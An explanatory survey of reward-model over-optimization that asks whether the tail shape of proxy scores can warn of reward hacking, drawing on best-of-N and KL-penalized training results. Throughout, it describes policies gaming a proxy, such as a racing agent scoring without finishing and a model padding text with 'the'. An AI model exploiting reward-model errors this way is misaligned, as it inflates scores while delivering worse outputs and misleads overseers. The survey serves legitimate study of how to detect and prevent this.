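# Can the tail shape of reward-model scores warn of over-optimization?

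## What is over-optimization, and what would a tail-shape warning have to do?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to another model's output, most often a language model's response to a prompt. Developers usually have people read two responses and mark the one they prefer, then train the reward model to predict those choices. It can then score millions of responses that no person reads. Developers use these scores to train language models and to choose among finished responses.

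A response's *proxy score* is the number a reward model gives it. Its *true utility* is what the score should measure, such as whether the response is correct or whether a careful reader would find it helpful. The *error* is the proxy score minus the true utility. In ordinary use nobody observes true utility directly, so researchers who want to study the error need a substitute for it. They can check answers automatically, ask people, or use a stronger reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) took the last approach. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized against the smaller ones.

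*Over-optimization* occurs when further optimization raises the proxy score while the true utility falls. Many authors call it reward hacking, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites an agent that learned to score highly in a racing game without ever completing the course.

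### Two ways to optimize a proxy

Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the model generates N responses independently, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimization for the proxy score.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. Over many rounds the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left to itself this process can carry the model far from where it started, into regions where the reward model never saw any training data. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the starting one. A policy here is just the set of probabilities with which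 a model produces each possible response. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the optimized policy, the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two agree, and it grows as π comes to favour responses that π₀ would rarely produce. Training then seeks the policy with the largest value of

average proxy score − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the price of moving away. The problem has an exact solution, which Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, take as their starting point: multiply each response's original probability by e^(s/β), where s is its proxy score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible response, so training only approximates it. But the formula makes the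 direction plain. As β shrinks, the probability moves towards the highest scores.

Best-of-N also in effect produces a new policy, and its KL divergence from the original depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. Gao and colleagues caution against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, since reinforcement learning produces far more of it.

### Why true utility can rise and then fall

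Khalaf and colleagues liken best-of-N to an auction in which each bidder estimates what an item is worth. The highest estimate wins and is usually too high, so the winner overpays. Similarly, the top-scoring response among many is likely to have a score that is too high, and adding candidates creates more chances for a response to be selected because of a large scoring error.

Let u be a response's quantile, the fraction of possible responses to the same prompt that score below it. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner of N draws, the response with the highest score, lies below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, N·u^(N−1). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) build their analysis in *Whether or Where?* on this density. At N = 64, the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of scores is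 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

Now write Q(u) for the *calibration curve*, the average true utility of responses at score quantile u. The average true utility of the winner is Q averaged with that density:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Suppose a reward model scores computer programs, and a program has true utility 1 if it works and 0 if it does not. Over the lower 99.5% of scores, the share of working programs rises steadily with the score, from none at the bottom to nearly all at the top. The remaining 0.5% of programs score higher because of some superficial feature, perhaps a confidently worded block of comments, and none of them work. So Q(u) = u up to u = 0.995, and 0 above that.

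| N | Average score quantile of the winner | Winners from the top 1% of scores | KL divergence | Selected programs that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.0% | 0 | 49.5% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 3.9% | 0.64 | 78.0% |
| 14 | 0.933 | 13.1% | 1.71 | 86.6% |
| 64 | 0.985 | 47.4% | 3.17 | 71.1% |
| 256 | 0.996 | 92.4% | 4.55 | 27.5% |

The proxy score improves throughout the table, but true utility peaks at N = 14, and by N = 256 the selected program works less often than one picked at random. The defect lowers the average quality of all programs by only half a percentage point, so a test that averages over all scores would hardly detect it. Gui and colleagues show that, in general, a change to Q within the top fraction δ of scores can alter V(N) by at most Nδ times the range of true utility. A defect in the top thousandth therefore hardly matters at N = 10 but may largely determine V(N) at N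 = 5,000.

Khalaf and colleagues allow for true utility to rise and then fall, improve throughout, decline from the first step, or decline and then recover. They call the peak, where there is one, the hacking threshold, and a warning has to come before it.

### The upper tail and its shape

If optimization selects outputs from the top of the score distribution, it makes sense to study that part separately. The *upper tail* is the region of the largest values. It has no natural starting point, so the analyst picks a *threshold*. The amount by which a score exceeds the threshold is its *exceedance*. MathWorks' documentation page *Generalized Pareto Distribution* gives an example from manufacturing. A normal distribution may fit the sizes of most washers from a factory well but fit the largest ones badly. To model the largest ones, the analyst can record only the washers above a certain size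 and fit a separate model to their exceedances.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, supplies the model. For a broad class of distributions, exceedances over a high enough threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*. In the notation of Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, the probability that an exceedance is larger than y is

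(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

which becomes e^(−y/σ) when ξ is zero. The scale σ stretches or shrinks the tail. The shape ξ is the *tail index*, and it governs how quickly extreme values die out. Take σ = 1 and ask how often an exceedance is larger than 10. With ξ = 0.5 the answer is one time in 36. With ξ = 0 it is about one time in 22,000, and with ξ = −0.5 it never happens, because the tail stops at 2.

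The sign of ξ also sorts distributions into three domains, according to how the largest value in a big sample behaves. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, review them with standard examples:

- In the Fréchet domain ξ is positive and the tail falls like a power of the value, as it does for the Pareto distribution, a common model of large fortunes.
- In the Gumbel domain ξ is zero. The normal and exponential distributions belong here.
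- In the Weibull domain ξ is negative and the distribution has a finite upper end. The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is the simplest case.

(The names set a small trap: the ordinary Weibull distribution, familiar to engineers, belongs to the Gumbel domain.)

"Heavy-tailed" does not mean the same as "ξ is positive". Under the usual definition, which Kwa and colleagues use, a distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(ax) times the probability of exceeding x grows without limit for every positive a. This includes every distribution in the Fréchet domain, but also the log-normal (the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal), which has ξ = 0. A tail index of zero therefore does not show that a tail is light. Estimates of the index can also be wrong. *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) applied two standard estimators to log-normal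 data, and both gave values much higher than the true zero.

### The proposal

Kwa and colleagues gave the reason to expect that tail shape could warn of over-optimization. They proved that when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with no gain in true utility, even if it hardly moves from the starting policy. When the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, weakening the KL penalty can make true utility arbitrarily large, if true utility has no upper limit. The error can't be measured without knowing the true utility, so they looked at the proxy scores instead and reasoned that light-tailed scores are "a strong indication" of light-tailed error.

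That inference suggests a safeguard that takes little computation. The operator collects proxy scores, chooses a threshold, estimates ξ from the scores above it, and stops training or reduces N if the estimate enters the dangerous range. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses a related method to select among sampled responses. It estimates a tail shape from the scores for each prompt and selects more cautiously when the tail looks heavy. Because the scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a "heavy" tail there means that many responses score close to the maximum.

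### What would count as a useful warning

The main attraction of a tail-shape warning is that it needs no labels (judgements of true utility). Someone with plenty of labels has little use for a tail index, because they can plot true utility against N and stop at the peak. HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, does roughly this with paired proxy and true scores. A tail-shape rule loses most of its advantage if it needs fresh labels to set its alarm level for every new task or reward model.

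The alarm also has to come before true utility peaks. The harm from a late alarm depends on the method. With best-of-N, the operator can return to a smaller N because no weights have changed, though users will already have received the worse responses. After reinforcement learning, the operator has to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lose the training done since. An early warning is difficult because the evidence is as rare as the problem itself. In the programming example, true utility peaks at N = 14, but a set of 14 responses contains one of the deceptive programs only about 7% of the time, so someone watching only those 14 scores would usually see nothing wrong. A larger pool gives evidence from further up the tail, but Gui and colleagues show that no finite pool can guarantee that true utility keeps rising at budgets larger than the pool.

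False alarms matter because over-optimization may be uncommon at the budgets people actually use. When Gui and colleagues tested learned reward models on public sets of responses, capping N produced a clear gain on held-out data in nine of 130 cases. An alarm that caught all nine and went off wrongly in only a tenth of the others would give about 12 false alarms for nine true ones. Operators would soon learn to ignore it, or would needlessly give up much of the benefit of a larger N.

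Finally, the tail index has to provide information that cheaper measures do not. For evaluations of language models in general, Zhou asks whether tail shape still distinguishes between models once their average score and the average of their worst tenth are known. In principle, two models can match on both figures and still differ in ξ. For reward models, a strong competitor is rank accuracy, which measures how often a reward model puts the better response first. Gui and colleagues used it to predict where a cap on N would help, and it scored 0.972 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss. Their own measure, the *tail excess* (the average true utility among the top-scored responses minus the average over all responses), scored 0.983, too small a difference to separate the two. Both measures require labels. The only measure they tried that uses scores alone, the spread of the top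 scores, reached 0.355. This result doesn't support using ξ, but it doesn't rule it out either, because spread and tail shape are different properties.

How strictly to apply these standards depends on when the check takes place. An *audit* examines a reward model before use, so the auditor has time to draw a large pool of responses, pay for some labels and analyze the results. Gui and colleagues present the tail excess as an audit. An *alarm* has to work while optimization is running, usually from scores alone. For best-of-N, a good audit may largely replace an alarm. The language model stays fixed, so the distribution of scores for a given prompt is the same at N = 4 as at N = 400, and a large enough pool shows in advance what a larger N will find. But in reinforcement learning, each update changes the responses that the model produces, so an audit of the starting model may contain hardly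 any of the responses that will later score highest.

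## Why would the tail of the error decide whether optimization helps?

The theory behind a tail-shape warning starts from a simple model of how a reward model goes wrong. Write R for true utility and ε for the error, so that the proxy score is

S = R + ε.

The analysis assumes that the error is independent of the utility, so the reward model is as likely to overrate a bad response by a given amount as a good one. A very high score can then come from a very good response or a very large error. Optimization keeps helping only while high utility remains a plausible explanation for high scores, which depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

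### Explaining a high score

Suppose a correct answer has utility 1, a wrong answer has utility 0, and the two are equally likely. An answer that scores 4 is either correct with an error of 3 or wrong with an error of 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is correct equal the error's probability density at 3 divided by its density at 4. For any score s, the odds are p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the error.

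The table gives the chance that an answer is correct, given its score, for three error distributions, each with scale 1. The Gaussian (normal) density falls like e^(−t²/2). The Laplace density, two exponentials placed back to back, falls like e^(−|t|). The Student-t density with three degrees of freedom is proportional to (1 + t²/3)^(−2), so its tail follows a power law, with a tail index of 1/3.

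| Proxy score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2.3 | 86% | 73% | 76% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9999% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 4 is 33 times rarer than an error of 3, and an error of 20 is about 300 million times rarer than an error of 19, so high utility becomes the only credible explanation for a very high score. With Laplace errors, each extra unit makes an error rarer by the same factor, e, so every score above 1 gives the same odds, e to 1, that the answer is correct. With Student-t errors, an error of 4 is 2.5 times rarer than an error of 3, but an error of 20 is only 1.2 times rarer than an error of 19, so a score that high carries almost no information about whether the answer is correct.

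How common these scores are depends on the error distribution. With Student-t errors, about one answer in 6,800 scores above 20. With Laplace errors, about one in 500 million does, and with Gaussian errors, effectively none do. So a search of ordinary size will reach the uninformative scores if errors are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, give the intuition for utilities that can take any value. Among normally distributed values at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are more than five above it. Because extreme values become rare so quickly, a high total of utility and error is most likely to combine moderately large amounts of both. With heavy tails, a high total comes almost entirely from utility or almost entirely from error, and nearly always from error if its tail is clearly heavier.

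### The hazard-slope theorem

Gui and colleagues turn this comparison into a general result. They define the *hazard slope* of the error as the rate at which the logarithm of its density falls:

ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log p(t).

When utility is either 0 or 1, the log-odds that a response with score s is good equal the prior log-odds plus the integral of the hazard slope ψ(t) from s − 1 to s. The hazard slope is t for the Gaussian errors above and 1 for the Laplace errors. For the Student-t errors it is 4t/(3 + t²), which rises until t reaches √3 and then falls towards zero.

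The theorem covers any bounded utility. Let λ be the value that ψ(t) approaches as t grows. Then the average utility of responses with extremely high scores approaches

m(λ) = E[R·e^(λR)] / E[e^(λR)],

where E is the average over the starting policy's responses. In other words, take the original distribution of utility and multiply the weight of each level r by e^(λr). Best-of-N tends to the same limit as N grows. There are three cases:

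- If λ is infinite, as for Gaussian errors, utility approaches its maximum.
- If λ is positive and finite, as for Laplace and logistic errors, utility levels off somewhere between its average and its maximum.
- If λ is zero, as for Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors, utility returns to its original average. If any finite N did better than that, there is a best finite N.

This classification does not match the tail index. Gaussian, Laplace and log-normal distributions all have ξ = 0, but each falls under a different case. So even if the error's tail index is known to be exactly zero, that does not determine whether more optimization would help, do nothing or undo earlier gains. A positive index is more informative, because power-law errors with a regular density have a hazard slope that tends to zero.

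How quickly average utility returns to its overall average as the score rises matters as much as the limit. For Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues show that average utility at a high score s exceeds the overall average by about (ν + 1)·Var(R)/s. In the example this is 1/s, or five percentage points at a score of 20. The winning score under best-of-N grows roughly like N^(1/ν), so the benefit of selection shrinks like N^(−1/ν). With three degrees of freedom, N has to grow eightfold to halve the remaining benefit. The selected answer is correct about 73% of the time at the best budget, N = 11, but 66% at N = 100, 58% at N = 1,000 and 52% at N = 100,000. With Gaussian errors it is correct about 97% of the time at N = 1,000 and accuracy is still rising, though the share of wrong answers shrinks more slowly than any power of N.

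In this calculation, the error's tail index sets the best N, which is encouraging for a tail-shape warning. The best N is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and 22 to 24 with five. Tripling the scale of the errors hardly changes the best N and mainly affects the height of the peak there. If the additive model held and the error's tail index were known, an operator could roughly predict when to stop.

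The lighter the tail, though, the less the limit matters at practical budgets. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N up to N = 512 with uniformly distributed utility and six levels of correlation between score and utility. Errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at every correlation level, but errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced none, although the theorem puts them in the same class. The decline can also be delayed when a defect is rare. If errors are Gaussian except in a tiny fraction of cases, where they follow a power law, the hazard slope still tends to zero because those cases account for nearly all the extreme errors. Halving that fraction, however, doubles the range of N over which the defect is sure to stay invisible.

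A stronger guarantee holds when the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that the hazard slope never decreases. Best-of-N then never reduces utility, whatever N and the distribution of utility are. Gaussian and Laplace errors meet this condition. For any other density that is positive everywhere and reasonably smooth, some two-valued utility has an average that falls as the score rises over part of the range. But concavity is a property of the whole density, so measuring the tail cannot establish it.

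Independence also means that selecting for high scores can't push average utility below where it started, because a response with higher utility needs a smaller error to pass any given threshold. Kwa and Thomas leave the proof to the reader as an exercise. The reward model that overrated programs with confident comments did lower average utility at N = 256, but only because its large errors all fell on broken programs.

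### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Reinforcement learning can exploit heavy tails more efficiently than best-of-N because it can change the probability of particular responses directly. The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage, but Kwa and colleagues proved that when the proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no KL divergence.

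If the error follows the Student-t distribution, about one response in 900 million scores above 1,000, and those responses average about 1,500. The utility, 0 or 1, is negligible at this scale. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the original raises the average score from 0 to about 15. Its KL divergence from the original is about 0.15, less than that of best-of-2. If the policy instead produces responses that score above one million, but only once in 100,000 responses, the average score is again about 15 and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. In both cases at least 99% of responses are unchanged, so the share of correct answers can move by at most one percentage point.

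The proof follows the same steps. Choose a constant c and a high threshold t, and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t. These responses score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) × log(1/P(S > t)).

For a heavy tail, log(1/P(S > t)) eventually grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases while the gain remains. Since c was arbitrary, the gain can be as large as desired. For Laplace errors of scale 1, log(1/P(S > t)) grows in proportion to t, and a gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 however large t is. More generally, if the scores are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score.

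The construction still works even though a language model chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each choice adds a token to the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of complete responses corresponds to some way of choosing tokens. Kwa and colleagues add that if utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence must have almost the original utility. They call the combination of a very high proxy score and no gain in utility *catastrophic Goodhart*.

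The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the KL divergence is more likely to grow with the score than to vanish. They deliberately produced the basic pattern by training a language model with one billion parameters on a reward with an added heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", while adjusting the penalty to hold the KL divergence near a target. Partway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy score passed one billion. They note that capping the reward would have prevented this.

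They guarantee that, when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, unbounded utility grows without limit as the penalty's weight β goes to zero. The exact solution of the penalized problem shows why. It contains the factor e^(s/β), which splits into e^(r/β) and e^(ε/β) because s = r + ε. Since r and ε are independent, the policy reweights utility by e^(r/β) regardless of how these errors are distributed. In the example, the chance of a correct answer is 73% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 1/4.

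The error matters only because it determines whether the average of e^(s/β) is finite. With Gaussian errors, the average is finite for every β. With Laplace errors of scale 1, it is finite only when β is greater than 1, so the share of correct answers can approach 73% but not exceed it, the same ceiling as for best-of-N. With Student-t errors, it is never finite, and the penalized problem has no solution. Kwa and colleagues state their result for light-tailed errors in general, but letting β go to zero makes sense only when the tail falls faster than every exponential.

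They also consider a method with no KL penalty, which accepts only responses that score above a threshold t. As t rises, average utility returns to its original value if two conditions hold. First, the error must be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible. Second, the tail of utility must be lighter than that of the error by more than a linear factor. A response with utility r passes the threshold if its error is above t − r. When t is large, a subexponential error is hardly more likely to exceed t − r than to exceed t, so passing gives almost no information about r. Utility instead grows without limit, provided it has no upper bound, if the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance that it exceeds t, as for Gaussian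 errors. Laplace errors are neither subexponential nor light-tailed enough for this second result.

Simulations of best-of-N with N up to 65,536 support this. Utility rose steadily as N increased when the error was normal. When the error was log-normal or Student-t, utility rose and then fell in all six combinations that Kwa and colleagues tried, usually peaking at an N between 100 and 1,000.

### Useless or harmful?

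In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish utility that levels off under optimization from utility that declines. They take the responses in the top fraction α by proxy score and compute the correlation between score and utility within that group. If the correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, further optimization is useless, which they call a *weak* Goodhart's law. The law is *strong* if the correlation becomes negative, in which case further optimization does harm.

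With a uniformly distributed utility and exponential errors, the correlation is exactly zero beyond a certain point and utility stays constant. With normal utility and normal errors, the correlation also tends to zero, but only as slowly as 1/√(log(1/α)), and utility continues to rise. Power-law errors can make the correlation negative. In the Student-t example, wrong answers that pass a high threshold tend to score higher than correct ones, because errors above a high level exceed it by about half that level on average. A wrong answer needs an error above 20 to score above 20, and such answers score about 30 on average. A correct answer needs an error above only 19, and such answers score about 29.5 on average.

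The point at which selection becomes harmful also depends on the distribution of utility. For power-law errors and bounded utility, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and utility. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. But when utility also followed a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, one of their examples showed no harm until selection reached roughly the top one in four million. If utility has the heavier tail, the correlation in the top group tends to one as selection gets stricter, and the score becomes an excellent guide to utility. A heavy-tailed score could therefore mean that optimization helps or that it harms, depending on whether utility or error produced the tail.

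### When the error depends on utility

The favourable results all assume that error and utility are independent, which there are good reasons to doubt. Kwa and Thomas note that ambitious plans vary more in value and are also harder to evaluate, so large errors and extreme utilities should occur together. The relation may be reversed in some fields, since anyone can check a formal proof. Kwa and Thomas also warn that training a model by reinforcement learning differs from selecting responses above a threshold.

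There is indirect evidence that error and utility are dependent in language models. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, but Gao and colleagues had seen utility decline under strong optimization. Errors that are light-tailed and independent of utility should not produce a decline. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely reason, since optimizing for large errors may also select for features that people dislike. They allow for other explanations, including heavier tails in the models that Gao and colleagues used.

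The guarantee can fail even if the error averages zero at every level of utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. Nearly all very high scores then come from responses with utility in that range and a large error. Kwa and colleagues say average utility approaches 0 as the score rises, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because a response with utility near 1 needs slightly less error to reach the same score. With either limit, average utility stops improving, although every distribution is light-tailed. If the errors are normal but vary most for bad responses, selecting for high scores can even do worse than choosing at random.

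Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption in two specific cases. They also change the definitions, so that the labels now depend on where utility ends up:

- In the *benign* case, the correlation in the top group vanishes but utility still reaches its maximum.
- In the *weak* case, utility stays below its maximum.
- In the *strong* case, utility falls to its minimum.

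The Student-t example counts as strong under the 2024 definition because optimization eventually does harm, but as weak under the 2025 definition because utility ends at its average.

In their Gaussian case, let a be the variance of utility, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. The average utility of responses that score above a high threshold m is then approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

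Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, which makes the fraction positive, and conclude that dependence leaves the outcome benign. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, utility falls by a quarter of a unit for every unit the score rises, even though all the tails are Gaussian. A reward model this bad would be easy to catch, because utility would fall as scores rose, starting from the first step.

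In their heavy-tailed case, utility follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error follows a power law but tends to be larger when utility is lower. As the selection threshold rises, the average utility of the selected responses falls toward zero, its minimum. At a given high threshold, it falls further when the error has a lighter tail, the opposite of what a tail-shape warning would require. This difference disappears if we measure selection by the fraction of responses kept. The chance that the error exceeds the threshold shrinks at the same rate as the average utility, so the top 1% of responses have an average utility of about 0.01 whatever the tail index. Best-of-N selects by rank, so in this example the tail index doesn't predict how quickly it does harm.

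El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error has the same average and variance at every level of utility, but its tail is slightly heavier where utility is lower. Under strong enough selection, average utility falls without limit.

### Would a different penalty restore the guarantee?

The result about KL divergence depends on a feature of that particular penalty: it averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀, so even an enormous increase in the probability of a rare response costs little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose *Rényi divergence* instead. For an order q greater than 1, it is

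1/(q − 1) × log of the average of (π/π₀)^(q − 1),

where the average is over responses drawn from π. As q approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. In the Student-t construction, the policy that scored above 1,000 once in a hundred times had a KL divergence of 0.15, but its Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.4. For the policy that scored above one million once in 100,000 times, the KL divergence fell to 0.0003, while the Rényi divergence rises to about 18.3. Moving further out no longer makes the exploit cheaper.

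Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the average proxy score can rise. They assume that scores under the starting policy are *sub-Weibull*, meaning that the chance of a score deviating from the average by more than t is at most 2·e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. When θ is below 1, this permits some heavy tails, but it excludes every power law, including the Student-t distribution. For Rényi divergence of order 2, however, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar limit whenever the scores have finite variance, even for some power laws, such as the Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

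The greater weakness is that the theorem bounds the proxy score but not true utility. It rules out infinite scores at a fixed divergence, but a policy may still use all of that divergence to increase error. Their best-of-N result, that the proxy score grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ), has the same problem. Errors whose density falls like e^(−|t|^θ) with θ below 1 satisfy the sub-Weibull assumption, yet their hazard slope tends to zero. By the theorem of Gui and colleagues, utility under best-of-N therefore returns to its average even though the proxy score stays within the bound.

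In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured something closer to utility. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and evaluated it with a stronger one. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. With the KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they usually rose and then levelled off. The contrast was similar when the language model could search for nonsensical strings of tokens that the small reward model overrated.

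Part of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty, since every penalty had the same weight and the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence for any given policy. Raising rewards to a power while keeping their signs makes the tails heavier but leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so best-of-N would select the same responses before and after. Only a method that uses the size of the scores, such as reinforcement learning, could respond to the heavier tail.

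## Can scores alone show whether the proxy's tail can be trusted?

The theorems about over-optimization concern the tail of the reward model's error. Someone who monitors the model without labels sees only its scores, and has to infer the tail of the error from the tail of the scores. That inference can fail even if they know the score distribution exactly, which most of the examples below assume they do. Having to estimate the tail from a limited sample makes the inference less reliable still.

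### One ranking, three tail indices

Suppose a reward model's scores E follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A developer could just as well report exp(E/2) or 1 − exp(−E/2). Both increase with E, so all three versions rank the responses the same way, but their tails fall into three different domains. The chance that exp(E/2) exceeds x is the chance that E exceeds 2 log x, which is x^(−2), a power law with ξ = 0.5. The third version cannot exceed 1, and the chance that it comes within y of 1 is y², which gives ξ = −0.5.

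| Position of the response | E | exp(E/2) | 1 − exp(−E/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.69 | 1.41 | 0.29 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 3.16 | 0.68 |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.01% | 9.21 | 100 | 0.99 |
| Tail index ξ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Such conversions occur in practice. Hsu and colleagues start from scores between 0 and 1, convert each score s to 1/(1 − s), and estimate a tail index from the converted scores. Applying this conversion to the last column of the table produces exactly the column before it and changes the index from −0.5 to 0.5. If a developer replaces each score with its quantile, every reward model has a uniform score distribution and ξ = −1.

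Best-of-N compares scores but ignores the distances between them, so it returns the same response under all three versions. The earlier formula for its average true utility shows this:

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

The scores enter only through the quantile u. Gui and colleagues, who credit this set-up to Khalaf and colleagues, also work out what one more candidate adds:

V(N+1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u),

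where dQ(u) is the change in Q at level u. A new candidate matters only if it beats the current best. It jumps over level u if the first N candidates all lie below u and the new one lies above, which has probability u^N·(1 − u), and it then collects whatever Q gains or loses there. That probability is greatest at u = N/(N + 1), so larger budgets test levels closer to the top.

V(N) can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, because otherwise no part of this integral is negative. In the earlier example of the reward model for programs, Q rises up to the 99.5th percentile and then drops to zero. Adding a fourteenth candidate gains 0.475 percentage points from the rising part of the curve and loses 0.466 at the drop. Adding a fifteenth gains 0.415 and loses 0.464, so the best budget is 14 candidates.

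Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never has more turns than Q. When Q has a single peak, this is because each extra candidate multiplies the weight on level u by u, which shrinks the weights below the peak faster than those above it. Once the losses outweigh the gains, they do so at every larger N, so an operator who stops at the first unhelpful candidate has found the best N. The argument can fail for an average over prompts, because easy prompts may peak early and hard ones late, which gives the averaged curve several turns.

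None of this contradicts the theorem that heavy-tailed errors eventually cancel the benefit of selection, because the theorem assumes that errors are independent of utility, and rescaling the scores breaks that independence. Suppose utility is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, and the errors are Gaussian and independent of utility. Best-of-N then keeps improving as N grows. Exponentiating the scores gives them a heavy, log-normal tail but keeps their ranking, so best-of-N improves exactly as before. The errors now depend on utility, though, because exponentiating turns an added point of utility into a factor of e, which makes the scores of correct responses spread about 2.7 times as widely as those of incorrect ones. The theorem applies only on a scale where error and utility are independent, and we can't tell from the scores alone which scale that is.

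Comparisons between responses hardly constrain how far apart a reward model's highest scores should lie, and a tail index depends on those distances. Developers commonly fit reward models so that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. This gives the scores a natural unit, which could support using the tail index. But a difference of 10 already implies a 99.995% probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response, so comparisons can barely distinguish it from a larger difference.

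The invariance requires a strictly increasing transformation, which creates no ties, but rounding can make different scores equal. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) analyzed pools of responses whose scores were stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and on average only 6% to 40% of the scores for a prompt were distinct. Bfloat16 has about 26 values between 0.9 and 1, so the entire top 1% of the squashed scores above would have to share those values.

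Deliberate ties can be useful. If the operator caps the program scores at the 95th percentile and picks at random among programs that reach the cap, 87.5% of selected programs work at N = 256, compared with 27.5% without the cap. With the cap at the 99th percentile, only 53% work. A good cap depends on where Q starts to fall, and finding that point requires labels.

### Methods that use the size of the score

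Training with a KL penalty depends on the distances between scores, because its exact solution multiplies the probability of each response by e^(s/β). With β = 2, the three versions in the table lead to very different results. With E as the score, the top 1% of responses receive 10% of the probability. With 1 − exp(−E/2), they receive only 1.3%. With exp(E/2), the average of e^(s/β) is infinite and the problem has no solution. A positive tail index is therefore a warning for this kind of training, even when the same ranking is harmless under best-of-N.

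The difference arises because best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was, while training can make a rare response a million times as likely. Zhang and colleagues use a similar limit to conclude that best-of-N avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart for the reward distributions they consider.

Even in KL-penalized training, rescaling the scores changes only how much weight the top-ranked responses get, not their quality. For a given prompt, the exact solution's average utility is again an average of Q, with weights that rise with u. As β shrinks, that average changes in proportion to the covariance between Q and the score under the current policy. If Q never falls as u rises, the covariance can't be negative, so stronger optimization never lowers average utility on any score scale for which the solution exists.

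Some methods soften selection by giving every candidate a chance of being chosen that rises with its score. If that chance is proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the score and T is a temperature, the scale of the scores matters, as it does in training. Gui and colleagues replace s with the candidate's quantile, so that only ranks matter again. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and returns the best. It also uses only ranks, but when the scores are uniformly distributed it comes very close to the exact KL-penalized solution.

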